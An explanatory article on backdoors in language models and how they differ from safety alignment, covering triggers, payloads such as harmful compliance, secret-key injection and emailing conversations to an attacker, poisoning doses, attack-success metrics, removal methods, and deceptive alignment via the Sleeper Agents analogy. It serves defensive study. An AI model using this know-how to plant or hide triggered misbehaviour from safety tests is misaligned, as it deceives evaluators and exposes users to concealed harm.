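# Safety alignment and backdoor removal in language models: two defences and what each can fix

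## What are safety alignment and a backdoor in a language model?

Safety alignment is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model behave in a chosen way when its input meets a hidden condition, while the model behaves normally on other inputs. A model with both may refuse every harmful request in a standard test but answer the same requests when the hidden condition is met.

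Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, trace backdoors to earlier work on image classifiers. In that work, altered training pictures caused a classifier to give the wrong label to pictures with a certain visual mark, while it still handled unmarked pictures normally. A defender has far more possible behaviours to look for in a language model, because it can output any text, and run commands if it has access to a computer, whereas a classifier can only output one of its labels.

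### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a function that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The numbers inside the function are called weights, and there are usually billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each making a desired output slightly more probable.

The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse them. If a user asks how to do something dangerous, it may continue the text as a web page on the subject would.

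Developers then turn the base model into an assistant, the instruction-tuned (or "instruct") model that most people use. They begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data to pairs of a prompt *x* and a good response *y*. Training minimises −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁), which makes the response's tokens more probable given the prompt.

Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between responses instead of example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, a second model learns from their choices to score responses, and the language model is trained to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a scoring model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative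 to a frozen copy of the starting model. Some developers also use reinforcement learning with an automatic check instead of human judgement, such as whether a program gives the right result.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the whole training sequence on a small scale. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on general instructions, terminal commands and safe replies. Next they trained the models with DPO on a public set of safety preferences, and finished with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could grade.

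Refusal training is SFT and preference training on data that contain harmful requests, with refusal as the desired response. It makes the model less likely to answer such requests helpfully and more likely to open with words such as "I'm sorry". No one has shown that it removes information about the subject from the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes research suggesting that current alignment mostly constrains the first few tokens of a reply. It also describes work in which removing a single direction from a model's internal activity switched refusal off.

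### Low-rank adapters

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it freezes each original weight matrix W and learns only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W + BA. Suppose W is 4,096 × 4,096, which is about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W.

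The thin matrices for all the treated layers make up an adapter, a small file that people can share, load onto a model, remove, or merge permanently by adding BA to W. Several defences inspect or alter only the adapter, so they cannot detect or remove a rule stored in W. They also cannot work on a merged model, which has no separate adapter to inspect.

### Trigger and payload

The trigger is the input condition that activates a backdoor, and the payload is what the model then does. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They trained models to stop continuing a text and write "MY NAME IS BOB" whenever the words "Toska Meraki Tartle" appeared. A model with this "Bob backdoor" continues a paragraph about brewing normally, but writes "MY NAME IS BOB" if the three words are added at the end.

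Kim and colleagues define a trigger as a set of strings with an insertion rule τ that turns a prompt x into a triggered prompt τ(x). For the Bob backdoor, τ appends three words. The attacker uses standard supervised fine-tuning on a mix of ordinary prompt-response pairs and triggered pairs, in which τ(x) is matched with the attacker's chosen response. Since the two kinds of pair differ by the trigger, the simplest way for the model to fit both is to make its response depend on the trigger.

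A trigger can be an ordinary feature of a prompt. Researchers have used topics, writing styles, punctuation, a stated year and the language of the prompt. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a particular company's name, which a user might type without meaning to activate the backdoor. Li and colleagues therefore prefer to think of triggers as conditional patterns rather than single strings.

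The payloads in published experiments vary a good deal in how much harm they would do:

- Harmful compliance: the model answers harmful requests that it otherwise refuses. A backdoor with this payload is a harmful-compliance backdoor.
- Forced refusal: the model declines harmless requests, which makes it useless to whoever meets the trigger.
- A fixed insult: Kim and colleagues trained models to reply "You are stupid!" to any triggered prompt.
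- Code injection: the model slips something unwanted into a program, in the same authors' experiments a secret access key.
- A flipped classification label: the model calls a negative film review positive, or the reverse.

Only a backdoor that causes harmful compliance directly counteracts refusal training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a base model completes harmful text anyway, so researchers can measure such a backdoor only after safety training has taught the model to refuse.

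### How backdoors get in

In the research literature, attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI systems, lists pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF among the stages at which an attacker can poison a language model. Pretraining is the most exposed stage because it uses text from the web, where anyone can publish. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planting comments in public discussions and found that base models shifted towards the answers the comments favoured. The models learned a general preference with no trigger, and fine-tuning removed most of it in the larger models, but a backdoor could enter the pretraining data in the same way.

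An attacker who has the model's weights doesn't need to poison its training data. Editing methods can write the link between trigger and payload directly into chosen layers, and Li and colleagues describe one that needs only about 15 samples. The attacker then publishes the altered model. Instead of a whole model, an attacker can also share an adapter, a small file that victims merge into a model they already have. The survey also lists commercial fine-tuning services as a route, where a customer uploads data but has no access to the weights.

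Each route leaves a defender with different things to examine. Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to search, while someone who trained on a poisoned crawl has the data but may have to search trillions of tokens.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers long assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this in October 2025. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the text, and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

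The payload was gibberish, measured by perplexity, which rises as the tokens in a text become less predictable. An attack counted as successful if perplexity increased by 50 after the trigger. No model acquired the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250, and the increase passed 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

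The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data, even as it grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A backdoor that made OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size.

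Souly and colleagues overturned the assumption that more clean data dilutes the poison, but their figure of 250 poisoned documents was found for one easy payload in models of up to 13 billion weights. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, wrote that nobody knew whether the trend would continue in larger models or for payloads such as bypassing safety guardrails. Further training on clean data afterwards also weakened the backdoors, in some fine-tuning runs almost to nothing, and the study did not put its pretrained models through realistic safety training. Hu and colleagues later did something close to that, and their backdoors survived, but a harder payload needed more poison. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, a model with 4 billion weights issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts.

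### Two rates, and the one in the safety report

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. For the Bob backdoor, Bouger and colleagues appended the trigger to 1,000 fresh web texts and searched the output for the exact payload sentence. The clean harmful rate is the share of trigger-free harmful requests that the model answers. A person or a second model has to judge what counts as an answer.

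Suppose a model with a harmful-compliance backdoor is tested on 100 harmful requests. Without the trigger, it answers 2 and refuses 98. With the trigger added to each request, it answers 95. Its clean harmful rate is 2% and its ASR is 95%.

An ordinary safety report would include the 2% harmful rate on clean requests but not the 95% rate on requests with the trigger, because its evaluators use a list of harmful requests written by someone who didn't know of any trigger. A longer list would only make the estimate of the clean rate more precise. With 100 requests, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and with 10,000 the range would be much narrower. Even if one request in a thousand happened to contain the trigger, the expected overall rate would be 0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 95%, or about 2.09%. Evaluators also can't realistically find the trigger by trying phrases,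 since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. Research papers can report the 95% rate because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves and know the trigger.

Backdoored models tested in experiments behave much like the invented example. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none of those that didn't. When they replaced the trigger with a similar-looking phrase, it refused 93% of the time. The training set also included refusals to harmful questions without the trigger, so the same fine-tuning that taught the backdoor reinforced ordinary refusal.

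*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, gives both measurements for several payloads. The figures below are for Llama-2-13B-Chat, now an old model, with a one-word trigger. Each is the percentage of prompts on which the payload appeared.

| Payload | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
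|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | 54.31 | 57.08 | 100.00 |
| Fixed insult | 0.10 | 1.10 | 74.49 |
| Forced refusal | 0.00 | 0.50 | 91.50 |
| Harmful compliance | 10.53 | 9.09 | 90.91 |

ASR alone can be misleading, as the first row shows. In a task with two labels, a model gives the attacker's label about half the time without any attack, so the backdoor accounts only for the rise from 57% to 100%.

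In the last row, the untriggered figure is the clean harmful rate, which is slightly lower after the attack than before. The percentages suggest tests of a hundred prompts or fewer, so the drop is too small to be meaningful, but anyone comparing the two models' clean harmful rates would see no cause for alarm. For the other payloads, the untriggered figure only measures how often the payload appears without the trigger. Kim and colleagues call this the "accidental trigger rate" and measure harmful answers separately, because a model can produce its insult only when triggered and still have become worse at refusing harmful requests.

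A high clean harmful rate does not indicate a backdoor either. In the same benchmark, the original Mistral-7B-Instruct, a weakly aligned model, had no backdoor but answered 84.47% of harmful requests. After the one-word attack, it answered 57.92% without the trigger and 89.80% with it.

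## Are safety fine-tuning and backdoor removal the same problem?

Safety fine-tuning and backdoor removal both change a model's weights to stop it behaving badly, and both often rely on supervised fine-tuning with good answers. But safety fine-tuning is meant to make harmful answers rare across the prompts people are likely to send, while backdoor removal is meant to stop one hidden condition from having any effect. A method can fully achieve either aim without achieving the other.

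### The two goals in symbols

Let p_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives response y to prompt x. Let h(x, y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Safety training looks for weights that make this quantity small:

H(θ) = E[h(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y drawn from p_θ(· | x)

Here E means the average, and D is the set of prompts that the developer trains and tests on. If D contains only harmful requests without a trigger, H(θ) is the clean harmful rate. Developers use SFT and preference training as substitutes for minimising h directly. They also need the model to stay useful, because a model that refused everything would have H(θ) = 0.

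A model can behave badly on rare prompts even if its average rate of bad behaviour is low. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Hilton (2024) describes RLHF as good at improving average performance on the training distribution but lacking good guarantees for the worst case.

Kim and colleagues define removal without mentioning harm at all. Given a backdoored model with weights θ and a rule τ that inserts the trigger, the defender looks for new weights θ′ such that:

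p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

In words, the new model should answer a triggered prompt as the old model answered the same prompt without the trigger, and should answer plain prompts as before. Neither line contains the harm function h, and the trigger rule τ does not appear in H(θ).

Both lines use the backdoored model as the reference, not the clean model that the attacker started from. In Kim and colleagues' setting, the defender has the backdoored weights and knows the trigger, but has neither the clean model nor the training data. Removal therefore returns the model to its untriggered behaviour, even if that behaviour is unsafe. If the backdoored model answered 30% of harmful requests without the trigger, a perfect removal would leave it answering 30% with or without the trigger.

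Further training can remove a trigger's effect and still leave a model less safe than before. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a backdoored Llama-3.2-3B base model complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger and 10% of those without it. After further safety training on 50 examples of refusal, it complied with 100% of both. Checking only whether the trigger still made a difference would miss this failure. Comparing the new model's compliance without the trigger to the old model's 10% reveals it.

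The measurements in the experiments are looser than the definition. Kim and colleagues report only ASR for triggered prompts, so a model that replied to all of them with unrelated text would score 0%. For plain prompts, they report the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities are from the old model's.

### Why neither goal implies the other

An aligned model can contain a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model that did, and Li and colleagues produced another from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a Shakespearean passage of 60 to 70 tokens as the trigger. In a test on 50 harmful requests, Li's model complied with 82% of those with the trigger and none of those without it. Complying with no harmful requests when the trigger is absent is the best result that safety training can aim for.

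The attacker had a reason to keep it that low. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), who call this kind of attack "backdoor unalignment" in *Probe Before You Talk*, point out that an openly unsafe model would have more trouble passing a safety audit. So the attacker and the safety team want the same behaviour from the model on harmful requests that don't contain the trigger.

Removing a backdoor doesn't make an unsafe model safe. Li and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with no safety training, and it complied with 84% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 78% of those without it. They did not attempt a removal that met Kim and colleagues' definition, but by that definition it would lower the 84% to 78% and no further. The repaired model would still not be aligned, although the figures may overstate the danger somewhat, because Li and colleagues counted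 any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, and a small base model can fail to refuse without giving useful help.

Some payloads break no safety rule. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was the topic of Joe Biden and the payload was meant to be negative sentiment, but the attack produced praise instead. About 70% of the answers on that topic were positive, compared with 0.5% or less for other topics of the same kind. A safety evaluator would have no reason to mark praise of a politician as harmful, but users would still get answers that someone had secretly slanted.

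A backdoor that forces refusals is even harder to remove through safety training. In the version Kim and colleagues used, the model apologises and says it can't follow the instruction, which is the kind of response that refusal training rewards. Training against excessive refusal might discourage such responses to harmless requests, but the developer would have to include prompts with the trigger to affect the backdoor.

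The two goals can also conflict. When Kim and colleagues deleted a backdoor from one model without protecting its refusals, the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 14 percentage points, so their method, NEEDLE, explicitly protects refusals. Exact removal would avoid this because it would not change answers to prompts without the trigger, but practical methods only approximate exact removal.

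### If safety had to hold on every input

There is a good argument that these are one problem after all. Nothing in the idea of a safe model limits it to prompts that the developer happened to think of. An attacker chooses the input, so the average over D is the wrong thing to measure, and the right one is the worst case:

W(θ) = max over all x of E[h(x, y)]

A triggered prompt τ(x) is an input like any other, so a working harmful-compliance backdoor makes W(θ) high. On this view, the backdoored model in the previous example was never aligned, and the developer's tests were too weak to reveal this.

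This describes a safe model well, but nobody can compute W(θ) for a language model. There are already too many three-word triggers to try, and with the same vocabulary size of 50,000 there are about 10²⁸² possible sequences of 60 tokens, the lower end of the length of the Shakespearean trigger. Most of these sequences are gibberish, and a defender may have better methods than trying them one at a time, but a trigger can also be a topic or a writing style rather than a single string.

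*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a theoretical paper from ARC, formalises this difficulty. It studies which classes of functions a defender can protect when the attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If neither side has any limit on computation, defence is exactly as hard as learning the functions. If computation is limited, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which means hiding how a function works from someone who can inspect it. This result is evidence against the possibility of one procedure that guarantees safe behaviour on every input for every kind of model, but it doesn't establish that any particular language model is beyond repair.

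A defender also couldn't infer from a high W(θ) that a backdoor was present. Many models have universal jailbreaks, which are suffixes or prompt templates that make a model answer a wide range of harmful requests. Yi and colleagues suggest that these are a kind of "natural trigger", because they work like a planted trigger although nobody planted them. A model with a universal jailbreak fails the worst-case test even if its training data was clean.

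The worst-case argument is weaker still for other payloads. W(θ) only counts harmful answers, so it could be zero for a model that refused every harmless request containing the trigger. Safety training could even turn one backdoor into another by teaching the model to refuse every request containing the trigger, harmful or harmless. Li and colleagues note a similar mismatch in BEEAR, a removal method that trains a model to refuse when a simulated trigger is present. This training suits a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, but it can work against the defender if the attacker wanted to increase refusals.

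Widening h to cover every unwanted behaviour, including slanted answers and needless refusals, would require comparing triggered answers with plain ones, which is how Kim and colleagues define removal. A positive answer about a politician, for example, isn't wrong in itself. It is a symptom of a backdoor because the model would have answered differently without the trigger, and a defender can check that only by comparing the two answers.

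The distinction matters much less when the defender knows the trigger and the payload is harmful compliance. The defender can then add triggered harmful requests to D, pair them with refusals and continue ordinary safety training. If the defender also adds harmless triggered requests with normal answers, the training covers most of what backdoor removal requires.

### Backdoor insertion and safety drift

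A May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues distinguishes planted backdoors from safety alignment drift by what controls the bad behaviour. In planting a backdoor, which they call trigger-backdoor insertion, a trigger controls it. In safety alignment drift, continued fine-tuning moves the model significantly away from its original safety policy, and the change appears across a broad range of inputs without any trigger.

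Drift can happen even when the fine-tuning data look harmless. Li and colleagues reproduced an attack that uses only ten innocuous questions and answers, on subjects such as building a birdhouse. The attack cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused from 74% to 6%, and the share that Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused from 100% to 22%. Anyone who repeated an ordinary safety test would notice the change immediately, which is the main practical difference from a backdoor.

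The definition also includes drift towards too much refusal. In a test with poisoned data but no trigger, three models refused 24% to 27% of ordinary instructions. Most defences against drift target lost refusals, however, so from here on "safety drift" means a loss of safe behaviour across ordinary inputs after further fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single attack can cause both problems. They trained computer-operating models to download malicious software whenever an instruction ended with "you know." When half of the training examples contained this trigger phrase, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct attempted the download on 100% of triggered instructions, but also on 85% of plain ones. When about one example in six contained it, the rates were 70% and 35%. The trigger doubled the rate of attempted downloads in the second model, so that model had learned a conditional rule, but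 it also attempted the download too often on plain instructions to pass for a normal model. A defender who restored its ordinary behaviour would still have to deal with the trigger, and removing only the trigger's effect would leave a model that attempted the download about a third of the time.

### What each family of defences assumes

Defences differ in the source of danger they address. Safety training teaches a model to refuse. Hardening aims to make those refusals survive later fine-tuning by a careless or hostile customer. Realignment repairs a model after such fine-tuning has damaged it. Backdoor removal targets a rule that is already in the weights and may have done no visible damage.

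The table combines the assumptions Li and colleagues describe for individual methods with those Kim and colleagues state for removal. Individual methods vary, particularly in what the defender needs to have.

| Family | Who acts | When | What changes | What the defender holds | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The model's developer | Before release | The model's weights | The model, and prompts with good answers or human preferences | A low clean harmful rate, with ordinary helpfulness intact |
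| Hardening against harmful fine-tuning | The developer or a fine-tuning service | Before or during a customer's fine-tuning | The weights, or the way the fine-tuning runs | The model before the damage, and harmful prompts with safe answers (for some methods, harmful answers too) | The clean harmful rate stays low after fine-tuning, and the model still learns the customer's task |
| Realignment after fine-tuning | The fine-tuning service or the model's owner | After fine-tuning | The fine-tuned weights or the adapter | The fine-tuned model, with examples of harmful text or the base and instruct versions of the original | The clean harmful rate returns to about its earlier level, and task accuracy holds |
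| Backdoor removal | Anyone who has the weights of a suspect model | After the backdoor is in | The weights | The backdoored model and, depending on the method, the trigger, part of the payload or examples of safe behaviour | Triggered prompts get the old model's plain answers, and plain answers don't change |

Only backdoor removal is judged by how the model responds to triggered prompts. The other families of defences can fully meet their own standards without lowering the attack success rate (ASR). This isn't a defect, since they were designed for other threats, but it means that a good result against harmful fine-tuning is not evidence of protection against a backdoor.

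The defences also differ in timing. Hardening protects a model in a good state against future changes. It is too late for someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor, and the fine-tuning it was meant to withstand may never happen. Realignment and removal are easy to confuse because both come after the damage and the same person may do both.

The defender's data also limits what a method can find. Defenders usually don't know the trigger or the poisoned samples, so they rely on a small set of harmful questions with safe answers, or something similar. Li and colleagues warn that the defence may fail or make matters worse if the harmful behaviour in that set differs from the attacker's real aim. For example, a set of dangerous questions with polite refusals contains no information about a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code.

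### Conditional behaviour that nobody planted

Some models have hidden conditional behaviour that no attacker put there. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study how to suppress bad behaviour that a developer has already noticed, whatever its origin. They say their work differs from most backdoor research because they don't assume an attacker, don't need to detect the behaviour first, and check whether it returns after further training.

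Their starting models provide an example, measured before the researchers had planted anything. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a claim that a senior researcher had named a particular wrong answer. With the cue, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, switched to the suggested wrong answer on 26.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without it. Qwen3-4B did so on 19.8%. After the researchers trained the models to follow such cues, both figures exceeded 70%.

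Some of the switches in the untrained models may have been ordinary inconsistency, and the habit was far less regular than a planted rule. But like a backdoor, it is hard to notice because a test containing only plain questions would not reveal it.

Safety researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system would intentionally behave well in training so that it could behave uncooperatively later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the theoretical paper described above, compares this to a backdoor. The trigger would be whatever indicated to the model that training was over, and the payload would be the behaviour it had held back. As with a backdoor, training on average performance would not correct the behaviour if it never appeared during training.

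The comparison between backdoored and deceptive models is limited. An attacker plants a backdoor by writing training examples, usually with a trigger that the attacker could write down. A deceptive model would have no such examples in its training data, and the condition under which it misbehaves might be a judgement drawn from many small clues. Hilton's concern depends on whether the system can tell that it is in training.

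Researchers use planted backdoors as a stand-in for deceptive models mainly because they know the trigger and can measure the attack success rate (ASR) before and after a defence. They could not do this with a deceptive model whose trigger was unknown. He and colleagues use a planted cue as a controlled test for a similar reason, although the behaviours they care about can arise in ordinary training.

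The best-known experiment of this type is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that standard safety training had trouble removing. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors argued that the work went further than ordinary backdoor research because the models' reasoning was consistent with deceptive alignment. The author considered this a much stronger basis for comparing them with realistic deceptive models.

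Another participant in the discussion of *Sleeper Agents* replied that the paper was a reminder that a backdoor can persist once it is present, but did not establish how likely the danger was. The commenter found it easy to argue that malicious people might poison pretraining data, but harder to argue that such behaviour would arise naturally. ARC likewise describes its own results as limited by the strength of the analogy.

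The objection is right that the experiment can't show how likely a model is to develop deceptive reasoning unaided, because Hubinger and colleagues trained it into some of their models on purpose. But a planted backdoor that survives safety training is still a counterexample to the claim that such training reliably removes hidden conditional behaviour. When a defence does remove a planted backdoor, that is weaker evidence that it would remove behaviour a model developed unaided, because a rule tied to one fixed phrase may be easier to erase than one that developed gradually and depends on many clues.

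Some direct evidence suggests that a defence against planted triggers can also work against unplanted ones. Yi and colleagues built a detector for harmful-compliance backdoors and also tested it on universal jailbreaks. It averaged over 96% on the jailbreaks and over 99.6% on the planted backdoors, on a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect separation. But the detector checks whether an input makes the model less likely to refuse a harmful request, which both kinds of trigger do. A deceptive model might keep refusing such requests and misbehave in some other way, which the detector would miss.

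## Why can a model look aligned and keep a hidden trigger?

Training changes a model most on the prompts it answers badly. A model with a harmful-compliance backdoor already refuses nearly every harmful request that lacks the trigger, so more refusal training on such requests has little to correct. Ordinary safety tests miss the backdoor because their prompts almost never contain the trigger. Even so, further training removed the backdoor in several experiments.

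### Why refusal training has little to correct

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss, and the gradient is the set of slopes of that loss with respect to each weight. The steeper the slope, the further each training step moves the weight.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that a model either refuses a request or complies with it. It refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is an internal score. The loss on a refusal example is then −ln p, and the slope of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − p). For a backdoored model, the numbers might look like this:

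| Harmful request | Probability of refusal | Loss | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| With the trigger | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |

One triggered request would push the model towards refusal 98 times as hard as one plain request. If a training set of 10,000 harmful requests contained ten with the trigger, those ten would supply about 9% of the total push. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered requests in the data. The gradient for a training set is the average of its examples' gradients, so a prompt outside the set contributes nothing, however badly the model answers it.

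Reinforcement learning has the same gap. The model produces several answers to each training prompt, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If all the answers to a harmful request without the trigger are refusals with about the same score, the update barely favours any of them over the others.

Unlike SFT, DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. At the start of training, it pushes the model towards refusal equally hard on a prompt it already refuses and on one it answers. In the simplified model above, the slope is 0.05 for both rows of the table when DPO's strength setting is 0.1, a common value. DPO therefore keeps strengthening refusal on plain requests after SFT would almost have stopped, but it still can't learn directly from triggered requests that aren't in its data.

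### Why tests miss the trigger

Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger. The chance that a random test of 10,000 prompts includes it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. For a 95% chance, the test would need about 3 million prompts. Even if the 10,000 prompts did include the trigger, an evaluator might not notice one more harmful answer, because a model with a 99% refusal rate would already give about 100.

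This calculation assumes that the trigger is rare. Some triggers are common in everyday use and still absent from tests. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model needs each token's position because its attention mechanism would otherwise ignore word order. Those positions also reveal how long the input is, so an input can set off the backdoor even if its text is entirely ordinary.

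One of their backdoors made a model issue a command to email the conversation to the attacker once the conversation grew long. The model issued the command 1% of the time in conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of the time between 500 and 700 tokens, and 78% of the time beyond 700. The last two figures come from only 46 and 32 trials, but the difference is large. A test of short single questions would almost never activate this backdoor, even with millions of questions, while users could activate it by continuing to chat.

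### Plain and triggered prompts share weights

The same weights process plain and triggered prompts, so training on plain prompts can change what the model does when the trigger is present. This weakens the gradient argument, which would be close to a proof if separate parts of the model handled the two kinds of prompt.

In a very small model of this, the log-odds of refusal are z = a − bt, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. With a = 4.6 and b = 8.5, the model refuses 99% of plain harmful requests and 2% of triggered ones, as in the table. SFT on plain requests can only change a, because b has no effect when t is 0. But raising a also makes the model more likely to refuse triggered requests. If a reached 8.5, the model would refuse half of them, while its refusal rate on plain requests would rise only from 99% to 99.98%.

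Getting there would take about 46 times as much training as raising plain refusals from 50% to 99%, because the slope shrinks as refusal becomes more certain. Even then, the trigger would still subtract 8.5 from the score, so later training that lowered *a* could bring the behaviour back, which is known as reactivation.

A real language model has billions of weights and no tidy a and b, but the same effect has a general form. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean training examples, and let g_b be the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. After one small training step of size η on clean examples, the backdoor loss changes by approximately:

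−η (g_c · g_b)

The dot product g_c · g_b multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. A step of clean training weakens the backdoor if this sum is negative, strengthens it if the sum is positive, and leaves it unchanged if the sum is zero. The mathematics doesn't fix the sign in advance, so we need experiments to find out whether a backdoor survives.

### Realignment removed short triggers but not long ones

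In an early study, *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) directly compared ordinary loss of alignment with a backdoor. They used Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all now obsolete. They first fine-tuned each model on harmful questions with answers, using no trigger. The models then answered between 94% and 100% of 300 harmful test questions. Realignment with only 20 harmful questions paired with refusals, plus 400 ordinary conversations for the Llama models, reduced this to 0% in every case.

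Cao and colleagues then planted harmful-compliance backdoors and applied the same kind of realignment at three intensities, each with more passes through the data than the last. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that the 13-billion-weight Llama model answered. The first row is for the model without a backdoor, and the other rows give the ASR.

| Trigger | Before realignment | Light | Medium | Heavy |
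|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary loss of alignment) | 94.0 | 0.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Short phrase | 98.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| A few unrelated words | 97.3 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Many unrelated words | 98.7 | 59.3 | 52.3 | 25.3 |
| Long passage of verse | 99.0 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 72.0 |

All the realigned models with backdoors refused between 98.7% and 99.7% of harmful questions without the trigger, but their attack success rate (ASR) with it ranged from 0% to 93%. The refusal rate on plain harmful questions therefore did not show whether realignment had worked on the backdoor.

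The first row fits the gradient argument. A model that answers almost every harmful question gives refusal training a lot to correct, and 20 examples were enough. The result for the short phrase doesn't fit, because that model already refused 91% of plain harmful questions before realignment. Training had much less to correct, yet the backdoor almost disappeared. Training on plain questions must have changed the weights that the triggered questions also relied on.

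To explain why the trigger's length mattered, Cao and colleagues compared neuron activity in the middle layers of the 7-billion-weight model. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding the short phrase to a harmful question hardly changed the pattern, with similarities of 0.93 to 0.95. Adding the long passage changed it much more, with similarity falling from 0.72 in the earliest layer they measured to 0.43 in the latest. They argue that with a short trigger the model still mostly processes the harmful question, which realignment affects, while a long trigger dominates the model's activity and so survives realignment.

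Similarity can't be the whole explanation. The long string of unrelated words produced about as little similarity as the verse, between 0.71 and 0.52, but its backdoor was easier to remove. After medium realignment of the 7-billion-weight model, that backdoor still worked on 76% of questions, compared with 92% for the verse. Coherent text may give a model a more distinctive pattern to recognise, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

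### Survival through safety training

Hu and colleagues note that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, another experiment from before 2025, also survived clean safety training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) questions whether the set-up was realistic, because it required an attacker to control a fine-tuning stage between pretraining and safety training, with a large amount of malicious data. This objection concerns how likely an attacker is to get such access. The backdoors still survived, though the amount of malicious data may have made them harder to remove than most.

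*AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the size of the dose. The researchers poisoned preference data to plant backdoors that made open models from 2023 and 2024 comply with harmful requests. One trigger was a fixed sentence. A language model wrote the other to suit each prompt, so no single phrase appeared throughout the data. The researchers then gave the models three passes of safety training on Anthropic's public harmlessness preference data.

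| Trigger | Share of data poisoned | ASR before safety training | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 1% | 50% | 26% |
| Fixed sentence | 5% | 64% | 44% |
| Varies with the prompt | 1% | 29% | 22% |
| Varies with the prompt | 5% | 57% | 47% |

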